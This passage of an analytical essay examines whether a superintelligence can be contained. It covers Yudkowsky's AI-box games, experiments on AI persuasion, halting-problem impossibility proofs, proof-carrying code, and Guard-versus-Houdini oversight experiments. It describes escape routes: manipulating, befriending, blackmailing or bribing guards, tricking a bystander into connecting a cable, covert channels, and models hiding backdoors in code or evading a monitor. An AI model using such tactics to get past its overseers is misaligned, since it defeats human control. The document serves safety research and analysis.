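Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean that July. He promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. The players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though Yudkowsky says he followed the restrictions on the AI player anyway.

People later offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. Then he stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

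Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and proposes changes to the rules. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, another player describes giving in.

The games are a good counterexample to the claim that two hours of text can't persuade anyone who has firmly decided to say no. At least two people who had said they couldn't imagine being persuaded let the AI out, even though it was played by a human. The games don't show how often this would happen. Yudkowsky's five opponents were volunteers, and even if they had been a random sample, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. His early policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI system would persuade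 them. He thought the later players were mostly curious.

The results are even harder to use because the transcripts are secret. Yudkowsky understandably worried that readers would see a winning argument and decide it wouldn't have worked on them. But without transcripts, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper became convinced that it would be right to release a real AI system or gave in for a reason that applies only to a game, such as wanting other people to take the danger seriously. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A later survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), is less careful. It reports that he was "often able to convince the gatekeepers" but doesn't give the number of games.

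It's hard to know whether the game is easier or harder for the AI than real life would be. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a small sum and endangers nobody. The rules also forbid some obvious defences, including ending the conversation and having a laboratory test the cancer cure. But the AI player isn't superintelligent and can't escape through a software flaw, which real systems did in 2026. The gatekeeper also has to hold out for only two hours, whereas real guards might have to do it for decades. If they had a 1% chance of giving in each year, they would have about a 63% chance of giving in within a century.

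### How persuasive AI systems already are

Controlled experiments now give much better data on machine persuasion, although on a different task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change people's opinions on policy issues. The humans included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The expert humans did worse than the AI systems, even with preparation time, practice and £1,000 bonuses on offer.

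In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinions by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with a control group. The debaters did less well, even after using a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them:

| Persuader | Average words per reply | Average seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
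| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The canvassers, tested separately, were 5.9 points behind. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

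In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The model increased the average donation by about 21p compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by about 7p.

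As the table shows, the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the speed and length of its replies. The restricted version made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how far people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

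This is somewhat encouraging for anyone designing a box, because a slow channel with short messages made these systems less persuasive. But it only brought them down to the level of a coached championship debater, and Yudkowsky won his games while typing at human speed. A superintelligence might also persuade people by choosing the right argument rather than making many, in which case a word limit would help less.

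### Why a guard is not a stranger

The participants had no reason to see their conversation partner as an enemy and little to lose by changing their minds. A trained guard would expect the system to try to persuade them and would know the arguments against giving in. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI advantage over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). They didn't test anyone who had instructions to resist, so we can only guess at the effect of training.

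Opening the box is also a bigger step than changing an opinion or making a small donation. Someone can move 14 points towards a policy without acting on it, and giving a few pence to a children's charity breaks no rule. A guard who opens the box risks losing their job and, if they believe the warnings, endangering everyone. We therefore can't infer much from an average shift in opinion about how many guards would do it. But one guard would be enough, and the system could look for the one most likely to give in.

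Guards would also spend far longer with the system than participants did in the donation conversations, which typically lasted ten minutes. A system that talked to the same people every day could learn what each of them cared about. The survey of AI safety lists deception, friendship, blackmail and bribery among the ways it might use this knowledge. In the paper on alien messages, the system speaks at night to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. That guard might open the box while being wrong only about whether the system is honest.

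When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading wouldn't help if a guard had already opened the box, but it suggests making guards wait between deciding to release the system and releasing it, with no further contact with the system in the meantime. The study didn't measure how much of the effect fades within a few days, so we don't know how long the wait would have to be.

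Using several guards could help more, depending on whether each can open the box alone. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of persuading any one guard, and the guards decide independently. If three guards must all agree before the box opens, the chance of release is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If any one of the three can open it, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. In practice, the guards wouldn't be fully independent, since an argument that works on one might work on the others. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers, including one where the AI can speak to each member in secret, but said he had no time to run them.

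*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) offers some practical grounds for hope. Most research on human error in security concerns the public or staff scattered through a large company, but very few people need direct contact with a confined AI system, so its owners can screen and train them carefully. When the guidelines appeared, however, nobody had explored countermeasures to the tactics used in the AI-box games. Screening may also miss an employee who would release the system for ideological reasons.

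The guidelines also describe a kind of release that the AI-box game deliberately excludes, in which someone frees the system without realizing it. The action may look harmless, especially to someone outside the small group of trained staff. That person might plug in a cable because a message asked them to.

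## Is there a proof that containment is impossible?

The arguments against boxes so far have come from thought experiments and a role-playing game, so a designer could hope to answer them with a better box. A mathematical proof that containment is impossible would rule that out. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) claims to give such a proof, and newspapers reported it when a journal published a revised version in 2021. The theorem is correct, but it establishes much less than the title suggests.

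### The halting problem

Some computer programs halt, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the total, and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards without a limit. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a program could try every combination of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and halt if it finds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This program runs forever because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem. Running the program could not have proved it, because a program that hasn't halted after a year might still halt the next day.

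The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether the program will halt on that input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such algorithm exists. A question that no single algorithm can answer correctly for every input is called undecidable.

To see why, suppose someone has written a perfect halt-checker. A programmer could then use it as a component of a new program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program as its input:

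1. Contrary asks the halt-checker whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary halts.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if the checker's answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "runs forever". The checker is wrong either way, so it isn't perfect. This holds however the checker works, so even a superintelligence couldn't write a perfect one.

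### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define a function Harm(R, D), where R is a program and D is its input. For a superintelligence, D might be as complicated as the state of the world. Harm returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm and lets R run only if the result is FALSE.

The proof shows that anyone who had Harm could use it to solve the halting problem:

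1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I. If that run ends, HaltHarm then carries out HarmHumans, an operation that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone by itself, because it runs in isolation from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. TRUE means that T halts on I, and FALSE means that it runs forever.
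5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no algorithm computes Harm correctly for every program and every input.

If T is the Fermat program, for example, a checker can't say whether HaltHarm is dangerous without in effect settling Fermat's Last Theorem.

The proof doesn't depend on harm or superintelligence. If we replace HarmHumans with an instruction to print the word "cabbage", the same steps prove that no algorithm can tell which programs will print "cabbage". Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953. It covers any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't.

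So every harm-checker will fail on at least one program, either by giving the wrong answer or by never giving one. It doesn't follow that most programs are hard to classify, that any particular AI system is, or that a program is dangerous just because a checker can't classify it.

### From the theorem to the title

The journal version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". By this definition, a computer sealed in concrete isn't contained, even though it harms nobody, because the concrete also blocks its harmless actions. The title therefore means roughly that no algorithm can always block the harmful actions and allow all the others, though many readers will have taken it to mean that the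 machine will get out.

The authors also assume that the superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that HarmHumans is among the operations available to it. They need this to get from a theorem about all programs to a conclusion about one superintelligence. The simulation assumption is modest, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could do the same. They quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". By the same reasoning, no algorithm can predict whether a person who follows arbitrary instructions will do harm, yet nobody concludes that prisons are impossible.

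*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, points out that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet we have a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. The makers of a machine that could run any program could also design it not to run whatever it comes across.

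This answers the theorem, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a superintelligence looking for a cure for cancer would probably write and run its own programs. These wouldn't be arbitrary, but people might still be unable to predict their behavior. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unintended consequences and considers this a great potential source of risk.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, has worked in areas such as train scheduling. But they think it works only for highly restricted programs, and that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

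They also use busy beavers as an example. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that starts with a blank tape and writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting. When the journal version appeared, the best known machine with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 rivals. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This shows that people can answer particular cases of an undecidable question. But the proof came 35 years after the winning machine was discovered, and that machine is far simpler than any modern AI system.

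The journal version says only that "total containment" is impossible, whereas the 2016 version said "containment". It adds that people could use approximate methods if they accepted an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. This is a much weaker claim than the one in the title, but it may still be too pessimistic, because a checker's errors can all be false alarms.

### A checker that refuses when in doubt

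A conservative checker approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and refuses everything else. If its definition of harm is right and its proofs are valid, it never approves a harmful program. The halting theorem allows this because the checker doesn't have to determine whether the programs it refuses are harmful. For example, it would refuse the HaltHarm program built around Fermat's equation unless it could prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

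The price is that it refuses some safe programs. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are safe, and the checker has an hour to examine each one. It refuses all 100 harmful programs. These invented figures show what might happen to the safe ones:

| Safe programs | Number | Approved | Wrongly refused | Value of each | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 500 | 480 | 20 | £1,000 | £20,000 |
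| Complicated | 400 | 60 | 340 | £10,000 | £3,400,000 |
| Total | 900 | 540 | 360 | | £3,420,000 |

The checker approves 60% of the safe programs, but the owners get only 24% of the £4.5 million that the safe programs are worth, because the most valuable programs are also the hardest to prove safe. The checker has refused 460 programs, and 78% of them were safe. If the staff learn this, they will be tempted to overrule the checker.

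The theorem doesn't determine how large these losses must be. It guarantees that a conservative checker will refuse some safe program, but that program needn't be among these 900. Lengthening the time limit or writing programs to be easy to check might reduce the 360 wrong refusals.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint, argues that for a sufficiently general system no checker can have all three of the following properties:

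- Soundness: it approves only safe systems.
- Completeness: it approves every safe system.
- Tractability: it finishes in a reasonable time.

A conservative checker with a time limit gives up completeness, which is probably the right property to give up if a single wrong approval could be catastrophic.

### Finite machines and barriers that don't predict

Turing's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory and time. A real computer with M bits of memory has only 2ᴹ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without halting or receiving new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same cycle forever. Its halting problem is therefore decidable.

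This is little help in practice. A computer with just 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has tens of billions of bits. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) adds that checking one computer this way would take a much bigger computer, which would itself need checking.

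Gumbau Mezquita also objects that a system that modifies itself might become a machine that nobody has checked. Even if people can check one finite machine, no algorithm can establish a safety property for every possible finite machine. The objection matters for a system that can rewrite itself freely, but an owner can forbid changes until someone has checked them.

Time limits are more useful. If the owner stops every program after a million steps, a checker can run HaltHarm in a sandbox for a million steps and see whether it reaches HarmHumans. But this works only when the harm happens inside the computer or the checker can recognise the harmful step. A program could take one second to design a drug that injures someone a year later, and the sandbox run would not show the injury.

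A barrier can also work without prediction. Melo and colleagues propose placing a second program, called a judge, between an AI system and the world. The judge checks each answer after the system produces it and replaces any it rejects with a harmless dummy. This works for any system that is certain to halt, so they also want to limit how many steps a system can take. The filter makes the system slower and sometimes less accurate. They admit that the main difficulty is defining the judge, because someone has to specify what makes an answer acceptable.

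Physical barriers can be even simpler. A computer with no connection to a printer can't print "cabbage", even though no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would print the word if a printer were connected.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues relies on a barrier in its third step, which assumes that T can't hurt anyone because it is isolated from the world. But if isolation makes every possible T harmless, then isolation contains every possible T. The theorem applies only to a machine that has HarmHumans available, and a box is supposed to remove that operation. However, people want answers from the box, and an answer may be a program or a recipe that is very hard to judge. The theorem then applies to any attempt to judge all such programs perfectly, but it doesn't show that the box will fail to contain the machine.

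### Making the machine supply the proof

A conservative checker would refuse fewer safe programs if each one arrived with a proof of its own safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a plan for controlling superintelligence on this idea, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. People could therefore accept a proof from a system they don't trust, as long as that system didn't write the checker.

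The plan divides the work into four steps:

1. AI systems discover the knowledge or method needed for a task.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification of what the program must and must not do.
3. AI systems write a program to meet the specification.
4. AI systems prove that the program meets it.

Special hardware would run only programs that come with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to make and release a virus. The AI system wouldn't release a design without a proof that the design was safe for humans, the data centre wouldn't run an uncertified AI system, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would also require their own proofs. The group would have to get past all of these checks.

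They expect most of the approved programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, because the inner workings of a language model seem too messy to verify. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI tools would then translate what it had learned into code. They admit that a system might need human-level general intelligence to translate its own knowledge this way, and some researchers think it would be too late by then. They suggest having a second AI system examine the first one's network instead.

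Melo and colleagues similarly recommend starting with a few operations proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. This produces an unlimited supply of verified systems, even though no algorithm can verify every system that someone else might build.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only their approach guarantees control. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful system may find that way. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that a flaw exists, because a finite machine might be perfectly safe even if the shortest proof is too long for anyone to find. Their stronger argument is that a hostile system could manipulate other kinds of evidence, such as its results on a safety test.

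The main objection is that a proof covers a model of the world, and the world may differ from the model. For example, engineers could prove that the DNA synthesiser never makes a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. But if a superintelligence designed a new pathogen, the machine would make it and the proof would still be valid. To prove that no product of the machine will ever harm a person, the engineers would need a precise and accurate model of human biology, which nobody has.

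The same gap exists in computer security. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to write a specification that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. If a guard gives the AI a password, the AI can enter with valid credentials, so the break-in satisfies the specification. Lampson's covert channels are another example, because a proof that a program sends no messages does not cover how busy the program makes the computer, unless the model includes timing.

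Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem. One of the research challenges they list is finding limits on the error when engineers treat a physical device as a computation. If engineers knew that a lock's real behaviour could differ only slightly from the model, they could design for the difference. This seems achievable for a lock, but much less so for a society of people who read a superintelligence's advice.

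In 2023, the best evidence for the plan included a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems, and seL4, the core of an operating system, which people had verified with enormous effort. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, which makes the fourth step look more realistic. But better proofs don't establish what the specification should include or whether the model has left something out.

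### Broader claims of impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On Controllability of AI* that nobody can fully control advanced AI by any method, including alignment. He complains that researchers have never shown that the control problem is solvable, although computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can hope for safer AI but not completely safe AI.

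Yampolskiy is probably right that nobody can guarantee complete safety, but few engineers expect that of anything. His argument also needs the claim that, where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This is hard to accept, because a barrier that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 1% would be extremely valuable, even though 1% would still be far too high. The lack of a proof that control is possible also doesn't prove that it is impossible. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between using "impossible" to mean a mathematical proof from stated axioms and using it to mean "I can't see any way to do that", and much of the case against control is of the second kind.

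Gumbau Mezquita gives a proof of the first kind for systems that rewrite themselves. He shows that, for certain ways of rewriting, no algorithm can determine for every system whether its next version will keep a safety property. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

This doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is never 7, and suppose each rewrite adds 1 to all the program's answers. A program that always answers 6 is safe now and unsafe after one rewrite, so his theorem covers this way of rewriting. But a program that starts by always answering 8 will go on to answer 9, then 10, and so on, so anyone can prove that it will never answer 7, even though it never stops changing. His theorem rules out a method that works for every self-modifying system, but it leaves open whether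 builders could design a system whose changes are provably safe.

He also proves that any checker which only tests a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs will approve some system that misbehaves on others. This is a good reason not to rely on testing alone. The result doesn't apply to a checker that reads the program, since a short proof can show that a program which doubles whole numbers always returns an even number.

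Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen instead start from the physical needs of machines. Making computer chips takes extreme temperatures and toxic chemicals, and the conditions that suit machines are often deadly to people. If machines could maintain and reproduce themselves without human help, their parts would vary. Parts whose side effects helped them survive and spread would become more common, whatever goals the designers had given the system. Landry and Ellen argue that no control process could detect and correct all of these side effects, because monitoring each part takes many more parts, which have side effects of their own. They conclude that the machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people.

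Critics reply that an aligned superintelligence would notice this danger and act to prevent it. Ellen answers that the system couldn't track enough of its effects to do so. But it wouldn't have to track them all. A thermostat keeps a room warm without following every molecule of air, and machines could monitor the oxygen level similarly. Landry and Ellen would need to show that some fatal change must escape every such measurement. That claim is related to the principle of requisite variety in the study of control systems. Without showing this, they have described a serious long-term risk but haven't proved that control is impossible.

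Formal results are most useful for rejecting impossible promises. If a company claims that its software can correctly sort every possible AI system into safe and unsafe, regulators can dismiss the claim without examining the software, much as a patent office can dismiss a perpetual-motion machine. If the company claims only that it has verified one system, regulators need to ask what the proof assumes about the hardware and the users. No theorem in this section gives the probability that a particular overseer will fail to stop a particular system, so researchers have to estimate it by running experiments.

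## How large a capability gap can overseers bear?

People often assume that the smarter side wins, usually without specifying how much smarter it has to be or how often it wins. The chess rating system quantifies both, and researchers have used it to measure how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones.

### Elo scores

An Elo score is a rating calculated from a player's past results. Only the difference between two scores matters. If one player's score is d points below another's, the weaker player's chance of winning is:

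P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

With d = 400, the exponent is 1, so P is 1/11, or about 9%. A gap of 200 points gives the weaker player about 24%, and a gap of 800 gives about 1%. In chess, where a draw counts as half a win, P is the weaker player's average score per game. The constants 10 and 400 are conventions.

The formula never gives the weaker side a zero chance of winning, however large the gap. But an overseer of a superintelligence needs much more than a chance of winning. To fail in only one contest out of 10,000, it would have to be 1,600 points stronger than the system it oversees. An overseer with less general ability than the system can therefore be reliable only if something about the task makes it the stronger player at that task.

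### Guards and Houdinis

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set 14 language models against one another in games where a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They gave each model two Elo scores for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They then compared these with the model's general score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

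They expected skill in a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level of ability, a model can't play at all, so a small improvement makes no difference. Above that level, skill rises linearly with ability. At a second, higher level, skill stops rising because the model already plays as well as possible. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, even if one is more capable in general.

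Engels and colleagues checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their scores roughly followed the predicted shape, with a plateau at each end. The upper plateau exists because the first player can always win, even against a superintelligence, by starting with 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21.

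So an overseer can bear any gap at all in a task that it can do perfectly and that favours its side. Checking a formal proof line by line may be such a task. Most oversight is harder, and the four main games were meant to resemble it:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to find the one secret Mafia member (the Houdini) among them. The Mafia member eliminates a player each night, and everyone discusses and votes each day.
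- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The Guard is a judge who has to pick the right answer from the transcript.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a fault in a working program. The program must still pass its original tests but give a wrong output for one input that the Houdini chooses. The Guard inspects the code for hidden faults.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the system escaped.

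### Overseeing in several steps

Nested oversight might bridge a large capability gap in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on. Oversight is easier when each step is smaller, but smaller steps mean more of them, and oversight has to succeed at every one.

Engels and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, where each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Let g be the total gap in general ability, n the number of steps, and h the Guard's head start, meaning how far a Guard outscores a Houdini of the same general ability. Slightly rearranged, the formula is:

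P = [1 / (1 + 10^((g/n − h)/400))]ⁿ

Suppose the total gap is 1,000 points. Neither side has a head start in the first game below, while the Guard has a 600-point head start in the second.

| Steps | General gap at each step | Success with no head start | Success with a 600-point head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.3% | 41% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.08% | 62% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.004% | 58% |

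With five steps and the head start, each overseer is 200 points less able in general but 400 points better at the game. It wins each contest ten times out of eleven, so the chance of winning all five is (10/11)⁵, or about 62%. Ten steps do slightly worse because there are more chances to fail. With no head start, the overseer is the weaker player at every step, and dividing the gap only adds contests it will probably lose. Nested oversight can therefore work across a much larger gap, but only if the game already favours the overseer.

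Even 62% would be a terrible safety record. Engels and colleagues point out that US standards call for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a nuclear reactor's core. They also consider having to repeat the whole process for new systems. If each repetition carries a 1% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half after 69 repetitions, which would take 69 years at one a year but less than six at one a month.

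### Success at a gap of 400

The researchers then fitted straight lines to the scores from the four games and estimated how often nested oversight would succeed at a general gap of 400, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Effect of general ability on Guards | Effect on Houdinis | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Clear improvement | Almost none | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Clear improvement | Smaller improvement | 13.5% |
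| Backdoor Code | Slight improvement | Large improvement | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Clear improvement | Almost none | 9.4% |

The last figure is close to the 9% from the Elo formula only by coincidence, because a gap of 400 in general ability isn't a gap of 400 in the game. The Debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while a random player almost never wins the other games.

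The rates differ because the Guard's starting position and the benefit of greater ability vary between games. In Backdoor Code, the Guards started well ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. But Houdinis improved much faster than Guards as general ability rose. In Wargames, the Houdinis hardly improved, so the low success rate seems to come from how poorly the weaker Guards did to begin with.

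The Backdoor Code result may be less alarming than it looks. Stronger Houdinis succeeded more often because more of their faults worked, and those working faults were no harder to detect than weaker Houdinis'. If that pattern continued, the stronger models' advantage would level off once nearly all their faults worked. But a much more capable model could also learn to hide its faults better.

Engels and colleagues recommend looking for kinds of oversight that favour the overseer at the start and in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees. This advice seems sensible and more useful than the percentages.

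### From games to real oversight

These percentages are not reliable estimates of the chance of controlling a real system. The models' general scores ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap was 274 points, and the rates at a gap of 400 are extrapolations that assume the lines stay straight beyond the data. A superintelligence would be much further outside the range, and nobody knows what its Chatbot Arena score would be or whether people's votes could measure its ability. Even for existing models, the votes partly reflect which style of answer people like.

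The games are also simpler than real oversight. Engels and colleagues note that their hidden faults are often obvious to a human and that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The debaters are supposed to oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers also instructed the models to play Houdini without training them for it, and training can make a large difference.

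Nested oversight needs two further assumptions. The first is that the steps succeed or fail independently, since the formula multiplies their probabilities, but related models might share a blind spot and all miss the same problem. The second is that a system that has lost to its Guard can be trusted to guard the next one. Losing to a Guard, for example by being caught as the villain in a game of Mafia, doesn't make a system honest, so in practice something else, presumably alignment, would have to make each overseen system trustworthy.

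Some of these limitations could make the results too pessimistic. Real overseers could combine several methods, and use people and ordinary software as well as a weaker model. They could also refuse to deploy a system they doubted, which no Guard in these games could do. The experiments provide their strongest evidence against the general rule that the smarter side wins, because how much ability helps depends heavily on the task.

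### Playing without a queen

Overseers start with advantages that don't depend on ability, such as control of the power switch and the choice of what to connect. Chess can be used to measure how much a starting advantage is worth, because a stronger player can give "odds" by starting without one of their pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program far stronger than any human, has special versions that play this way online.

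According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), one point of material is worth roughly 70 Elo points. At that rate, a knight (three points of material) is worth about 210 Elo points and a queen (nine) about 630. By the Elo formula, a player rated 630 points lower would normally score less than 3%, but an extra queen would make the match about even.

In November 2025, strong amateurs and masters in Jerusalem played 31 games against Leela Chess Zero, which started each game without a rook. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money for wins and draws. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 18 wins for the program, 8 draws and 5 wins for the humans. The project estimates that, under these conditions, an international master (rated about 2,400) would break even at rook odds and a strong grandmaster would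 break even at knight odds.

A large enough advantage can therefore make up for a very large difference in skill, but the humans had to play extremely well to keep that advantage. Every human winner played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, and some players with 90% to 92% accuracy lost.

The advantage is also worth much less when the human has to hurry. In three-minute games with two extra seconds per move, the same version of the program, still without a rook, won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The project estimates that humans play about 600 Elo points worse in these games than at the slow time limit, a difference nearly as large as the estimated value of a queen.

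Individual matches show the same pattern. The grandmaster Awonder Liang, playing Leela with an extra knight, won 1 game, drew 7 and lost 6. He won none of the ten games played at three minutes plus two seconds per move (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Joel Benjamin, another grandmaster, then played eight slow games with the same advantage. According to a message quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), he led 4–3 before the last game, so he could do no worse than draw the match.

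Stronger players did badly when they had little time. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. In early 2026, the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games against a program that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong succeeded with an overall score of 20–14, according to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The games allowed three minutes plus one second per move, and the project expected the program to do noticeably worse with each added minute.

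A fixed advantage can also stop being enough as the opponent improves. An older program, Komodo Dragon, had won 3 games, drawn 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters at knight odds. Leela's developers then trained a network specifically for games at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that it won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. The humans had the same extra knight in both cases, but the specially trained program made better use of a bad position. This is one reason to worry that models merely told to play Houdini don't show what a model trained for the role could do.

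Chess gives the weaker side some advantages that overseers of a superintelligence wouldn't have. The program can't break the rules to get its rook back, whereas an AI system might acquire computers, money or human helpers that its overseers had tried to keep from it. The human players also know exactly which piece is missing, and they can start again after a defeat.

In one way, though, chess is harsher than oversight, because a player has to beat the program to score a full point, while an overseer may be satisfied if nothing happens. The humans in Jerusalem won only 16% of their games but won or drew 42%. Some of those draws came easily because the program readily accepts a draw by repetition when it is far behind, and a real system might not settle for the equivalent of a draw.

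### What intelligence can't do alone

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has made a similar point about position by arguing that one modern human could not conquer the Stone Age. A time traveller might know about steel and antibiotics but would have no mine, furnace or laboratory, and couldn't build them without persuading many people to help. The traveller would also be vulnerable to people with spears while asleep. Much of modern people's power comes from their tools and institutions, which a lone traveller couldn't bring into the past.

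The example is a good argument against the view that superior knowledge immediately becomes power. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which would arrive in a world that already has factories, laboratories and computer networks, and which might run as many copies rather than act like a lone traveller. The comparison suggests that overseers should care a great deal about which tools a system can reach, since a system without them would be closer to the traveller's position.

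Some tasks also limit how much intelligence can achieve, even with good tools. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider chaotic systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially. After about ten days, weather forecasts from large simulations are less accurate than a guess based on the historical climate. If forecast errors doubled every day, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. Quantum physics also limits how precise the measurements can be.

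Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain may make parts of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people precisely over a long period. They show only that individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some circumstances, and they acknowledge that it is still an open question whether the brain as a whole does.

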